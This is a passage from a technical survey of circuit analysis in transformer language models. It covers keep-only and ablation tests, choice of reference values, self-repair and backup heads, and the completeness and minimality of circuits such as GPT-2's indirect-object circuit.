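A keep-only test replaces everything outside the set. It is the most demanding test of sufficiency, but it also disturbs the model most. For a set of 80 heads in a model with over a thousand, the test replaces more than nine tenths of the heads with reference values, so the kept heads may receive inputs unlike any they received in training. A good score is therefore strong evidence for the set, but a bad score could mean either that the set is missing important heads or that the replacements broke the model.

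### Ranked sets, random sets and fresh prompts

Researchers often decide how large a set has to be by ranking the heads, testing the top one, the top two and so on, and plotting the result against the number of heads, $k$. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used this kind of top-$k$ curve to study how Gemma-3-27B completes rhyming couplets. The first line might end in "fright" and its corrupted version in "fear". They patched heads at the line break, then counted how often the model's second line rhymed with "fear" instead. In one successful example from their wider patching experiments, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear."

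Patching any single head at the line break had no measurable effect. Ma and Rui then ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the rhyme word. Patching the top one, two or three heads did almost nothing, but patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of completions. Overwriting the whole residual stream at the best layer changed it in 63%, so five heads produced about three quarters of that effect. The rate stayed flat as more heads were patched, up to ten.

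The first three heads may still matter despite the flat start. A line either rhymes with the new word or it doesn't, so several heads may each make the new rhyme more likely before any completion changes. A logit margin would probably have risen more smoothly.

In a stricter version, Ma and Rui patched in only the changes that came from the rhyme word. Patching five heads changed 57% of the rhymes, or 90% of the full effect, but patching ten changed only 47% and fifteen only 32%. A larger set can therefore do worse than a smaller one, and the largest effect at any set size may be more informative than the effect of the largest set. The numbers are uncertain because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts. The 95% interval for the full effect is 48% to 78%.

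Random sets of the same size show how much any group of heads would achieve. Ma and Rui's random sets never changed the rhyme, at any size, but Rai and Ganguly found that random sets of six heads recovered most of their jet tagger's performance. The random sets should also come from the same layers as the chosen one. Heads in different layers differ in how much they contribute directly to the answer and how many later components they can affect, so a set drawn from the whole model may score badly just because of where its heads are.

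Khadka's results show that a weaker control can be easy to beat. For seven behaviours in GPT-2 small, the method found circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges out of about 32,000. Random sets with the same number of edges scored zero on all seven. But edges drawn at random from such a large graph may rarely form useful paths from input to output, so the comparison rules out little beyond chance.

Selecting heads by score can also exaggerate their effect. If a researcher scores 600 heads on noisy data and picks the best twenty, some will be chosen by luck, and the set's joint effect on the same data will look too large. Gao and Gao therefore tested each set on newly drawn prompts. This guards against luck but doesn't show that the set works on other kinds of prompt. In Llama, removing twenty readers worsened performance by 0.56 nats on new prompts with twelve examples, but had no detectable effect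 on prompts with six.

### The heads behind in-context learning

Gao and Gao report that about ninety heads in Qwen3-4B are readers. Separately, they ranked all heads by how much each directly contributes to the swing in the margin when the sentence to be labelled changes class. In Qwen3-4B, 14 heads accounted for half of this swing and 46 for 80%. In SmolLM3, the numbers were 8 and 45. The ranking uses direct logit attribution, so it shows how many heads write the answer but not whether those heads could produce it alone.

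To test sufficiency, the authors ran a keep-only test. They started with 67 heads that they had assigned roles to, then added eight from a search of layers 20 to 27 and four from a search of the earlier layers. This gave 79 heads, about 7% of the model's 1,152. They kept these heads and replaced every other head's output with its output on another, comparable prompt.

Gao and Gao replaced heads only at the query position, the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the label. At every earlier position, all 1,152 heads ran normally, so the model had already processed the examples and stored each sentence's class at the label that follows it. The test therefore shows whether the kept heads can find and use this stored information, but not which heads stored it. They rely on separate patching experiments for the storage step.

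The table gives the resulting margins in nats, calculated from the reported differences. "Symbol" labels are strings such as "foo" and "bar", and "rare" labels are strings such as "zorp" and "quil".

| Heads kept at the query position | Symbol labels | Rare labels |
|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 chosen heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about the same size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
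| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 chosen heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set of 189 | −0.09 | 0.16 |

The 79 heads clearly do something that random heads don't. Gao and Gao summarise their share as about 60% of the margin for both kinds of label, but the figure depends on the formula. Dividing the circuit's margin by the model's gives 49% for symbols and 59% for rare labels. Recovery, which takes the no-heads run as the zero point, gives 59% for symbols and 51% for rare labels. The circuit therefore seems to explain rare labels better under the first formula and symbols better under the second.

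Most of the missing margin comes from heads in layers 0 to 19. When the authors removed 640 early heads one at a time, 636 of the removals changed the margin by less than 0.02 nats. Yet replacing all the early heads outside the circuit lowered the margin by 0.16 nats for symbols and 0.29 for rare labels. They conclude that this loss is the sum of hundreds of tiny contributions and that there is no further part to name. If so, a longer list of heads could raise the score without making the explanation clearer.

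The set of 189 heads adds 110 that mattered in a later experiment with ordinary words as labels. Its recovery is about 2.3 for both symbols and rare labels, well above that of the intact model. By the difference score, however, keeping these heads gives a result further from the intact model than keeping none (0.89 against 0.69 nats for symbols, and 1.26 against 0.95 for rare labels).

Both scores are correct. The heads that the test replaced include more brakes, and replacing those brakes strengthens the answer. Gao and Gao regard the circuit as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. The result is good evidence that 189 heads are enough to pick the right label from the stored information, but poor evidence that they reproduce the model's confidence, which the omitted brakes help to set. In Llama, the two scores agree on symbol labels, where a set of 163 heads came within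 0.03 nats of the intact model, but the same set overshot by 0.75 nats on rare labels.

### How the reference value changes the verdict

The results above depend on what the authors put in place of the other heads. They first replaced each one with its average output over ordinary text. With only the 67 named heads kept, the margin for rare labels fell from 1.13 to −0.79, and that for symbols from 0.55 to −0.88. The margins were about the same when they kept random sets of heads (−0.83 and −0.79) or no heads at all (−0.82 and −0.81), so this test can't show whether the named heads are able to do the task.

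Gao and Gao attribute this to the ordinary-text values being, on average, 2.5 times further from the heads' real outputs than averages over the task's own prompts were. With about a thousand such replacements, the residual stream at the query position no longer resembled what the late layers normally receive. Reference values from matched prompts kept it closer to normal, and the named heads then did better than random ones.

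Miller and colleagues warned in 2024 that faithfulness metrics are sensitive to how a test is set up. Here, an unsuitable reference hid the difference between the named heads and a random set.

Even replacement outputs from matched prompts can give misleading results. Gao and Gao's data listed each prompt several times in a row with different labels, and their first version took replacement outputs from the next prompt in the list. When the labels were symbols, the next prompt had the same sentences with another pair of invented labels, so the replaced heads still carried information about the right class. As a result, the 79 heads appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats. After Gao and Gao corrected the mistake, the same heads fell 0.28 nats short of the intact model. When the labels were ordinary words, the next prompt had the two labels swapped, so the replacements favoured the wrong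 answer.

Replacing head outputs with their average over matched prompts can also give different results from taking them from a single matched prompt. An average over prompts with both answers contains little evidence for either. A single prompt may have the opposite answer, in which case the kept heads must outweigh evidence against the right label as well as do without the missing evidence for it. On prompts with ordinary words as labels, using a single prompt made the result 0.5 to 0.9 nats worse than using the average. There was no such difference with symbol labels, probably because few of the replaced heads carry evidence about invented labels.

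### Does limited output force the model to use many heads?

Gao and Gao also try to explain why this behaviour needs so many heads. They argue that each head can write only a limited amount. If a head pays attention $A$ to the labels, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two labels' vectors, its direct contribution to the margin is at most

$$\frac{A \, \lVert W_O W_V \Delta \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}{\sigma},$$

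with $d$, $\sigma$ and $W_O W_V$ as in direct logit attribution. This follows because the dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths.

In measurements of Qwen3-4B, no head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads (1.3/0.2 = 6.5). A swing of 1.3 nats needs at least four, because each head can go from +0.2 to −0.2. On the prompts where Gao and Gao broke down the answer head by head, the average margin was 0.68 nats, which also needs at least four heads.

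The arithmetic is correct, and heads do write nearly all of this margin, but the limit on each head only sets a minimum number of heads. The 14 heads that account for half the swing write about 0.05 nats each on average, far less than the limit allows, so the limit can't explain why the model uses 14 heads rather than four.

The bound also applies only to what heads write directly to the logits. Only about a third of the twenty readers' effect went straight there, and the rest passed through late heads and MLPs. The bound doesn't limit how much of the answer one head can control through these indirect routes, and two heads that represent the query's class do carry 40% of the swing, almost entirely through later heads. The bound is therefore more informative about the heads that write the answer than about the ninety readers.

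The 0.2 nats figure is not a fixed property of transformers either, because a head can write a lot if training gives it large enough weights. Gao and Gao trained a much smaller model on a version of the task, and it reached margins near 10 nats with only one or two readers in its last layer.

If there were many readers only because each one's output is limited, amplifying a few should make up for removing the rest. A test of this used three of the twenty readers. Doubling their output raised the margin by 0.40 nats for rare labels and 0.25 for symbols, while doubling three random heads raised it by 0.04 or less. Removing the other seventeen readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats for rare labels and 0.50 for symbols. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four still left it 0.46 and 0.44 below normal, and multiplying by eight made the result worse.

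The three heads recovered about half of the loss for rare labels but only an eighth for symbols. Gao and Gao conclude that the other seventeen carry information that these three lack. This fits the results but conflicts with their earlier claim that limited output alone forces the model to use many heads. Another explanation is that strong amplification itself causes damage. Multiplying the three heads by eight broke the model even when all other heads were intact, so the failure at eight times is weak evidence about what the seventeen contribute. The result at four times is better evidence, because that much amplification still helped the intact model.

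Amplification worked much better in the bracket study. Rai and colleagues multiplied only the outputs of selected heads, by up to two. GPT-2 XL, which had never correctly produced four closing brackets, reached almost 100% accuracy when they amplified ten of its 1,200 heads. But an answer counts as correct as soon as the right token has the highest logit, so a small gain in that logit can raise accuracy sharply. All the other heads were also still running. The experiment shows that amplifying ten heads can make the full model answer correctly, which is a weaker claim than that those heads can do the task alone.

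### How many heads a behaviour needs

The number of heads needed can change with the labels, even when the task and the model stay the same. When Gao and Gao used ordinary words such as "animal" and "food" as labels, the earlier set of heads in Qwen3-4B kept only about a quarter of the part of the margin that follows the examples, while the larger set of 189 heads kept nearly all of it. On prompts with invented labels, the extra heads attend to the labels in the same way but hardly affect the answer. Gao and Gao suggest that many more heads can copy a common word to the output than can copy an arbitrary string.

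In the bracket task, the number of useful heads depends on how many brackets the model has to close. The prompt "print(str(str(454" needs three, which the models produce as a single token. Rai and colleagues checked whether each head's own output favours the right token over the other bracket tokens. In GPT-2 Small, five heads were right at least 70% of the time for one bracket, five for two, two for three and one for four. GPT-2 Small as a whole was always right for one or two brackets, right 49% of the time for three and never right for four.

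In CodeLlama-7b, by contrast, a single head in layer 30 was almost always right for all four lengths, and did better than the full model, which averaged 96%. But this test measures a head's output while the whole model is running. The layer 30 head may depend on many earlier heads to compute the answer, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is a one-head circuit in the keep-only sense.

The design of the attention layers may matter too. In standard multi-head attention, every head computes its own keys and values, whereas in grouped-query attention several heads share them. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models, which use the standard design, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped one. Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until performance had fallen by 80%. The table shows how many heads were removed, from the smallest model to the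 largest.

| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the indirect object | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts known to the whole family | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The difference between the families is large, but these removal tests measure only how easily a behaviour breaks. A head whose removal breaks a behaviour may be far from sufficient to produce it. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head was in the first layer for both the names and the facts. A head there may do basic processing that many tasks need, so finding it may explain little about either task. Some numbers are also doubtful. The smallest Pythia model can't continue repeated sequences even before any heads are removed, and Venkatesh's text gives eight removals for fact recall in the smallest Qwen2.5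 model where the table has one.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the attention design because, as Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. The units may differ too. Removing one set of shared keys and values in Qwen2.5-1.5B affects six heads at once, while the same operation in Pythia affects one.

All three of Gao and Gao's models use grouped-query attention and still spread the reading step over many heads. But when they swapped the labels in Qwen3-4B and patched only the values that heads in a group share, three of the 72 groups in the reader layers carried about half of the effect. The transfer of label identity in this model therefore looks concentrated when counted by group, even though the reading step looks diffuse when counted by head.

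## Why a short route and a broad set can both be correct

In Qwen3-4B, two heads account for 40% of the change in the margin when the query sentence changes class, even though about ninety heads read the labels. These findings would conflict only if they attributed the same share of the same effect, measured the same way, to different heads.

### An example with eleven heads

Suppose the clean margin is 3.0 and the corrupted margin is 0, and the whole difference starts in one early head, A. Head A adds 0.5 to the margin by writing directly to the logits. Ten late heads read A's output, and each adds another 0.25. The total is 0.5 + 10 × 0.25 = 3.0.

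The table shows what a researcher would find by restoring different parts of this circuit in the corrupted run.

| What the researcher restores | Margin | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| A, letting everything after it recompute | 3.0 | 100% |
| A, holding the ten late heads at their corrupted outputs | 0.5 | 17% |
| The saved clean outputs of the ten late heads, leaving A corrupted | 2.5 | 83% |
| Nothing: the ten late heads recompute from the corrupted A | 0 | 0% |

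One researcher could report that a single head, A, accounts for 100% of the behaviour, and another that ten later heads account for 83%. Both would be right, because both figures include the same 2.5 of the margin. The first researcher credits it to A, where the signal starts, and the second to the late heads, which write it to the logits. The direct contributions, 17% from A and 83% from the late heads, add up to 100%.

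The last two rows differ only in where the late heads' outputs come from. In the third row, those outputs already contain A's effect, like the saved neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example. The ten heads therefore suffice only when their saved outputs are used, because the heads themselves produce nothing without A.

The model might also have a backup head that contributes nothing while the ten late heads work but adds 1.5 to the margin when the researcher removes them. Removing the ten then lowers the margin by 1.0 instead of 2.5. That is 33% of the margin, although the ten write 83% of it in the intact model. If the backup also gets its information from A, removing A still lowers the margin by the full 3.0. A researcher who relied on removal alone would then judge A three times as important as the ten late heads together, although they write five times as much of the margin as A does.

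### Serial, parallel and backup relations

In the example, two explanations can disagree for three reasons. The heads may be successive stages of one chain, they may make separate contributions that add up, or one group may take over when another is damaged. Removing two parts separately and then together gives a first indication of which relation holds.

| Parts removed | First alone | Second alone | Both | Both minus the sum |
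|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial: A and the ten late heads (no backup) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −2.5 |
| Parallel: A's direct path and the ten late heads (no backup) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Backup: the ten late heads and the backup head | 1.0 | 0 | 2.5 | +1.5 |

When two parts form a chain, removing either one interrupts the same signal, so adding the two separate effects counts that signal twice and overstates the effect of removing both. The sum is too small when one part backs up the other, because each can compensate when only the other is removed.

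Other arrangements can produce the same signs, so each relation needs a more specific test. To test for a chain, the researcher patches the early head while holding the later heads at their intact values. If the effect disappears, it was passing through the later heads, and if it stays the same, the two parts work in parallel. To test for a backup, the researcher measures the candidate's effect before and after removing the main heads. The researcher can also hold the backup at its intact output during the removal, which in the example would raise the effect of removing the ten late heads from 1.0 back to 2.5.

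Heimersheim and Nanda's two toy circuits showed that restoring parts and removing them can give different results. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) classifies such cases by type of logic gate. Removing parts from a clean run can miss inputs to an OR gate, and restoring parts in a corrupted run can miss inputs to an AND gate. Either operation alone finds all the inputs to an ADDER gate, which sums them. A study that uses only one of these operations may therefore report a short list of heads just because its test can't detect the others.

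### Two query heads that act through later heads

Gao and Gao tested for a chain in Qwen3-4B by holding later components fixed. An opposite-class query changes the margin by −1.33 nats. Patching only L22H10 and L23H26 from the changed prompt reproduces −0.53 nats, or 40% of that change, while patching random pairs of heads from the same layers moves the margin by less than 0.05. Patching all the attention outputs in layers 21 to 29 moves it by −1.10, or 83% of the full change. That range includes the two heads, so their 40% is part of the 83%.

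They then patched the two heads again while holding the queries of later attention heads at their intact values.

| What stays at its intact value | Effect of the two heads (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.53 |
| Attention queries in layers 24–29 | −0.14 |
| Attention queries in layers 24–35 | −0.04 |
| Attention queries in layers 24–35 and the late MLPs | −0.01 |
| The late MLPs only | −0.66 |

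Holding all the later heads' queries fixed removes 93% of the effect, which is strong evidence for a chain. The two heads write the class of the query item, and the later heads use it to select which labels to attend to. Holding only the late MLPs fixed increases the effect, because they normally reduce it.

The weights support the same account. Gao and Gao calculated which directions in the residual stream make the later heads attend to matching labels. Together these directions contain 64% of what the two heads write, compared with 4% for random directions.

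Removing the heads has a smaller effect than the patch, with a loss of only 0.14 nats for one head and 0.12 for the other. Removal replaces a head's output with its average over both classes, whereas the patch replaces it with the output for the opposite class. If the effect is roughly linear, removal should have about half the effect of the patch. The two losses add up to 0.26, very close to half of the patch's 0.53.

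But this short route is specific to one model. In SmolLM3-3B, no pair of heads accounts for 40% of the change, and in Llama-3.2-3B the effect is spread over layers 10 to 27.

### A weak link in Qwen3-8B

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for heads in Qwen3-8B that help turn recognition of politically sensitive content into a refusal. The study compared sensitive prompts with matched harmless ones and used direct logit attribution to measure how much each head directly pushes the output towards refusing and away from answering. Across 120 prompt pairs, head L17H17 contributed less than 1% of the total and ranked 292nd among 1,152 heads.

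Frank then swapped the head's output between the two prompts of each pair and measured the probability the model gave to a fixed continuation. Giving the sensitive prompt the head's output from the harmless one closed 1.13% of the gap between the prompts, and the opposite swap closed 0.34%. These effects are tiny but probably not due to chance. When Frank randomly reversed the signs of the paired differences 10,000 times, no trial gave an equally strong combined result. L17H17 had the strongest effect of the ten heads tested this way, but Frank did not run this test on the other 1,142 heads.

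Finally, Frank removed L17H17 and measured what later heads wrote. The direct contributions of five of the six later heads tested fell. For L22H7, the change was −0.028 logits, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to −0.020. The same procedure picked out one head in each of two smaller models:

| Model and head | Gap closed by removing the sensitive signal | Gap opened by inserting it | Later heads that wrote less |
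|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, L17H17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini, L13H7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, L13H2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The removal results support a serial link from L17H17 to the later heads that Frank tested. Frank calls L17H17 a gate that triggers those heads, but "trigger" suggests a component that controls most of what follows, like head A in the invented example, which writes 17% of the margin and controls all of it. L17H17 writes less than 1% of the margin and controls about 1%. The later heads tested also write less than 1% each, so the experiment doesn't connect L17H17 to the heads that write most of the signal.

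### Self-repair

In self-repair, the rest of a model makes up for part of the damage from removing a component. The first known case was the backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then showed in *The Hydra Effect* that whole layers can do something similar. When they removed one attention layer from a model recalling facts, another compensated. They had not expected this in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage redundancy.

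Self-repair seems to be common but incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text, focusing on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. For many heads in later layers, removing the head caused a smaller loss than its direct effect would suggest, but the loss was still noticeable.

The compensating component doesn't have to be a spare part. After removing the three main name movers in GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) compared what each later head wrote before and after. If $x_c$ is head $c$'s contribution to the margin before the removal and $y_c$ its contribution afterwards, its share of the repair is

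$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}.$$

Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39% of the repair. In the intact model, both lower the logit of the correct name. When the name movers stop promoting that name, the two heads suppress it less, so the margin recovers even though no new head has taken over the task.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works like this. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons account for just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers didn't simply remove these neurons but set them to a range of values, described by a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the neurons have their normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ they have their value for a matched statement with the opposite answer, and at $\lambda = 0$ they are halfway between. The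 contribution of a later component $r$ then follows

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the component's contribution when the neurons favour neither answer, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the component responds to them. Components with a negative slope are counterweights, which oppose the signal in proportion to the signal's strength, and those with a positive slope are relays, which pass it on. Of 81 later components tested, 52 were counterweights, 16 were relays and 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at two intermediate doses, depending on the model.

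In the invented example, a researcher could distinguish a counterweight from a dormant backup by halving the output of the ten late heads, which directly lowers the margin by 1.25. If a counterweight's negative effect on the margin shrinks by 1.5 when the heads are completely removed, it should shrink by 0.75 here, leaving a net loss of 0.5. A backup that responds only to complete removal would leave the loss at 1.25. The distinction matters for a circuit explanation because only the counterweight affects the intact model's margin.

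Ahmad and colleagues have good evidence for counterweights among the components they tested, but it doesn't show how common counterweights are. They chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for "true" and "false", and most of these were not attention heads. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same kind of line, and all seven were counterweights.

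### Finding a dormant backup

A completely dormant backup head has no effect in the intact model, so a test that changes one component at a time can't distinguish it from an irrelevant head. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and propose measuring each head's effect twice, by removing it first from the intact model and then from a model that already lacks a chosen set of main heads. They rank all heads by how much their effect grows.

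Removing the three main name movers in GPT-2 small changed the margin by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times the total damage of the separate removals.

Their ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the intact model. When they started from other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed the model about as much, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular name movers and not to damage in general. When they removed the name movers but held the highest-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, the margin dropped sharply, which confirms that changes in these heads had been sustaining it.

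The method still depends on the researcher choosing the right main heads to remove first. It also measures the size of a head's effect on the whole output, regardless of direction. If a head opposed the answer before the removal and merely stopped opposing it afterwards, its effect would shrink, so it would rank low even if it accounted for much of the repair.

### Four heads that seem sufficient but not necessary

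Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave Pythia-1B eight examples, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The model gave "dog" a probability of 0.048, compared with 0.443 when the example labels were balanced. Liu then copied the outputs of individual heads from the balanced prompt into the all-cat prompt. Copying the output of one head recovered 16.7% of the difference in probability, two heads recovered 39.1%, four recovered 87.6% and eight recovered 129.8%.

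Setting heads to zero, however, left the probability of "dog" close to zero. Liu concludes that the four heads are sufficient but not necessary, and attributes this to redundant pathways that compensate for the loss, as in the Hydra effect.

This may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Liu's results section describes the zeroed heads as those identified by direct logit attribution, L10H5 and L11H2. The recovery test used L10H5, L8H0, L7H2 and L10H4. If this description is accurate, the two tests shared only L10H5.

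The two operations also differ in that copying a head's output from the balanced prompt can add evidence for "dog", while setting the head to zero can only remove evidence for "cat". So "dog" might stay unlikely even in a model with no backup. The heads also seem to promote labels in general, because zeroing them made the model less accurate on balanced prompts too. A better test of Liu's explanation would be to remove the four heads, look for others whose effects grow, and hold those at their previous outputs.

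When Liu patched the path from L10H5 to L11H2, only 1.6% of the effect passed between the two heads. They therefore seem to work mostly in parallel, even though L11H2 is one layer later.

The jump from 39.1% to 87.6% also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the third and fourth heads together add almost three times as much as the first, which suggests that the heads strengthen one another. But probability is not a linear scale, and in log-odds the later heads each add less: the first head adds about 0.94, the second about 0.68, and the next two about 0.94 together. This is a rough calculation from the average probabilities.

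### Why single effects need not add up

Chains break addition even when every component responds linearly, as head A and the ten late heads show. Nonlinear responses create a separate problem, which Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure by comparing the effect of removing a component from a clean run with the effect of restoring it in a corrupted run. They call the difference the interaction:

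$$\text{interaction} = \text{removal effect} - \text{restoration effect} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H} \, \delta_B.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it. The matrix $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the margin with respect to the residual stream. If the margin responds linearly, the curvature is zero and the two effects are equal. Otherwise, the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

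Restoring a head and removing it can have effects of very different sizes. In GPT-2 small, restoring L9H9, a main name mover, raises the margin by 2.58, while removing it lowers the margin by only 0.29. The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Removing one can have a clear effect, but restoring one alone does almost nothing because the later heads that would use its signal also need other information.

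Interactions are smaller when the original and corrupted prompts are more similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all of GPT-2 small's heads by removal and by restoration on the indirect-object task. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92. When it contained three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. But using similar prompts doesn't solve the problem, because the name swap also leaves a repeated name in the corrupted prompt. As a result, all four induction heads, which help to pass on the repeated-name signal, drop out of the top 26.

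Groups of heads also interact with each other. The table shows how much the margin fell on average when Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with those from the three-name prompt.

| Heads replaced | Loss in margin |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the published circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Replacing every head does less damage than replacing the circuit alone. The other 118 heads increase the margin of the right name over the wrong one when the circuit is intact, but reduce it when the circuit has been replaced, so replacing them as well raises the margin by 1.08. A broad set's contribution can therefore change sign depending on whether the short route is working.

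The same approach gives mixed results for the known backups. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured their effects with and without the main name movers. Without them, L10H2's effect on the margin grew from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected for a backup, and L11H2 went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. But L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, which behave like name movers, had nearly the same effect either way, so by this test they contribute in parallel and are not backups.

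This seems to conflict with Gong and colleagues' high ranking of the known backups as a group, but the two studies measure different things. Gong and colleagues zero each head and look at the whole output distribution, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues insert outputs from another prompt and look only at the margin. Whether a head counts as a backup may therefore depend on what replaces its output and how the effect is scored, as well as on the head itself.

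Results for pairs of heads also show that the sign of an interaction isn't enough to identify a relation unless the researcher knows whether each head helps or harms the answer. All 36 pairs between the S-inhibition heads and the heads that supply them with information have negative interactions, as expected in a chain. But the S-inhibition heads have positive interactions with L10H7 and L11H10, the two heads that write against the right name, even though these pairs are not backups for each other. Without the S-inhibition head L8H6, L10H7 does only half as much harm, so removing both heads harms the answer more than their separate effects suggest.

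### Fifty-three components, thirteen or eight

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) counts the components behind a prediction in three ways. The model has the same architecture as GPT-2 small, but its 46,080 components are much smaller than heads, since each is a single MLP neuron or a single channel of an attention head. At the median, 53 components account for 90% of what the components write to the predicted token's logit, removing 13 changes the prediction, and 8 are enough to produce the token.

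The first count uses direct logit attribution, and it depends heavily on how Oskin treats contributions that cancel. Contributions against the predicted token total about twenty times the net amount in its favour. Oskin counts the largest positive contributions needed to reach 90% of that net amount, which gives 53 components. Reaching 90% of the total absolute size of all contributions would take 23,971.

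The count of 13 comes from removing the largest contributors in order until the model predicts a different token. On average, the token's logit falls by only about half of what the removed components contributed. Oskin attributes the difference to self-repair by the remaining components. The ratio is similar in the invented example, where removing heads that contribute 2.5 lowers the logit by only 1.0.

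To find a sufficient set, Oskin searches for a small set of neurons and attention channels that still produces the same token when all the others are zeroed at the position where the model makes its prediction. If a component in the set stops working because it has lost its inputs, the search adds the components that supply them, then removes any components that turn out to be unnecessary. Across 115 predictions, eight random components never produced the right token, and the eight largest direct contributors did so only 7% of the time. So besides components from the top of the list of 53, a sufficient set needs others that keep them working, just as the ten late heads needed A.

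The three counts use different standards of success as well as different operations. A sufficient set only has to make the right token the most likely one, even by a small margin, while the 53 components have to account for nearly all of the net contribution to that token's logit. The model also runs normally at every other position in the text, so the eight components can use information that the rest of the model has already computed. Other sets would also work, since searches from different starting points often found different ones.

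## Completeness and minimality as tests of a small circuit

A set of heads can reproduce a behaviour and still be a poor account of how the model produces it. The set may leave out heads that the model uses, or include heads that do nothing. A faithfulness score can miss both faults because it compares only the whole circuit with the whole model. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced two more criteria, completeness and minimality, and applied them to their circuit for the indirect-object task.

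Both criteria work by removing heads. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ any group of heads from the circuit. $M \setminus K$ is the model without those heads, $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without them, and $F$ is again the average margin. A circuit is complete if

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every possible $K$. When $K$ is empty, this is the ordinary faithfulness score. A circuit is minimal if, for each of its heads $v$, there is some $K$ without $v$ for which

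$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. A head therefore doesn't have to matter while the rest of the circuit is working. It only has to matter once the researcher has removed some of the others.

Wang and colleagues show why completeness is needed by imagining a model with two identical chains of components, either of which is enough for the task. One chain alone is a perfectly faithful circuit. But if a researcher removes that chain from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left while the model still works.

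### A circuit of 26 heads and a rival of 13

The full indirect-object circuit has seven classes of heads. Wang and colleagues compared it with a "naive" circuit that has half as many.

| Class | Role | Full circuit | Naive circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record at the word after the first "John" that "John" came just before | 2 | 2 |
| Duplicate-token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition | 3 | 2 |
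| Induction heads | Send a similar signal, using what the previous-token heads recorded | 4 | 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | Bring the signal to the final position and turn the name movers away from "John" | 4 | 4 |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and write her name | 3 | 3 |
| Negative name movers | Attend to names and write against them | 2 | 0 |
| Backup name movers | Contribute mainly when the name movers are missing | 8 | 0 |
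| Total | | 26 | 13 |

Evidence separate from the circuit's score supports these roles. To test the name movers, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's top five promoted tokens more than 95% of the time for each name mover, and less than 20% of the time for an average head.

For the S-inhibition heads, they patched in outputs from sentences in which they had changed the repeated name, its position, or both. The resulting margin was roughly

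$$2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}},$$

where each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The heads thus tell the name movers both where the repeated name stood and which name it was, and the position matters more than twice as much.

Running alone, the 26 heads reach 87% of the model's margin of 3.56 nats, a gap of 0.46. The 13 heads of the naive circuit come within 0.1 nats. If faithfulness were the only test, the naive circuit would be the better explanation, since it is half the size and closer to the model.

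### What the backup heads change

Completeness reverses this ranking. Let $K$ be the three name movers. Removing them from the full model lowers the margin by only 5%, to about 3.4, because the backups and other heads make up for the loss. Removing them from the naive circuit leaves the S-inhibition heads, which still signal which name to avoid, but no head whose function is to copy the other name. Wang and colleagues found that after removals of this kind, the model's margin was much higher than the naive circuit's.

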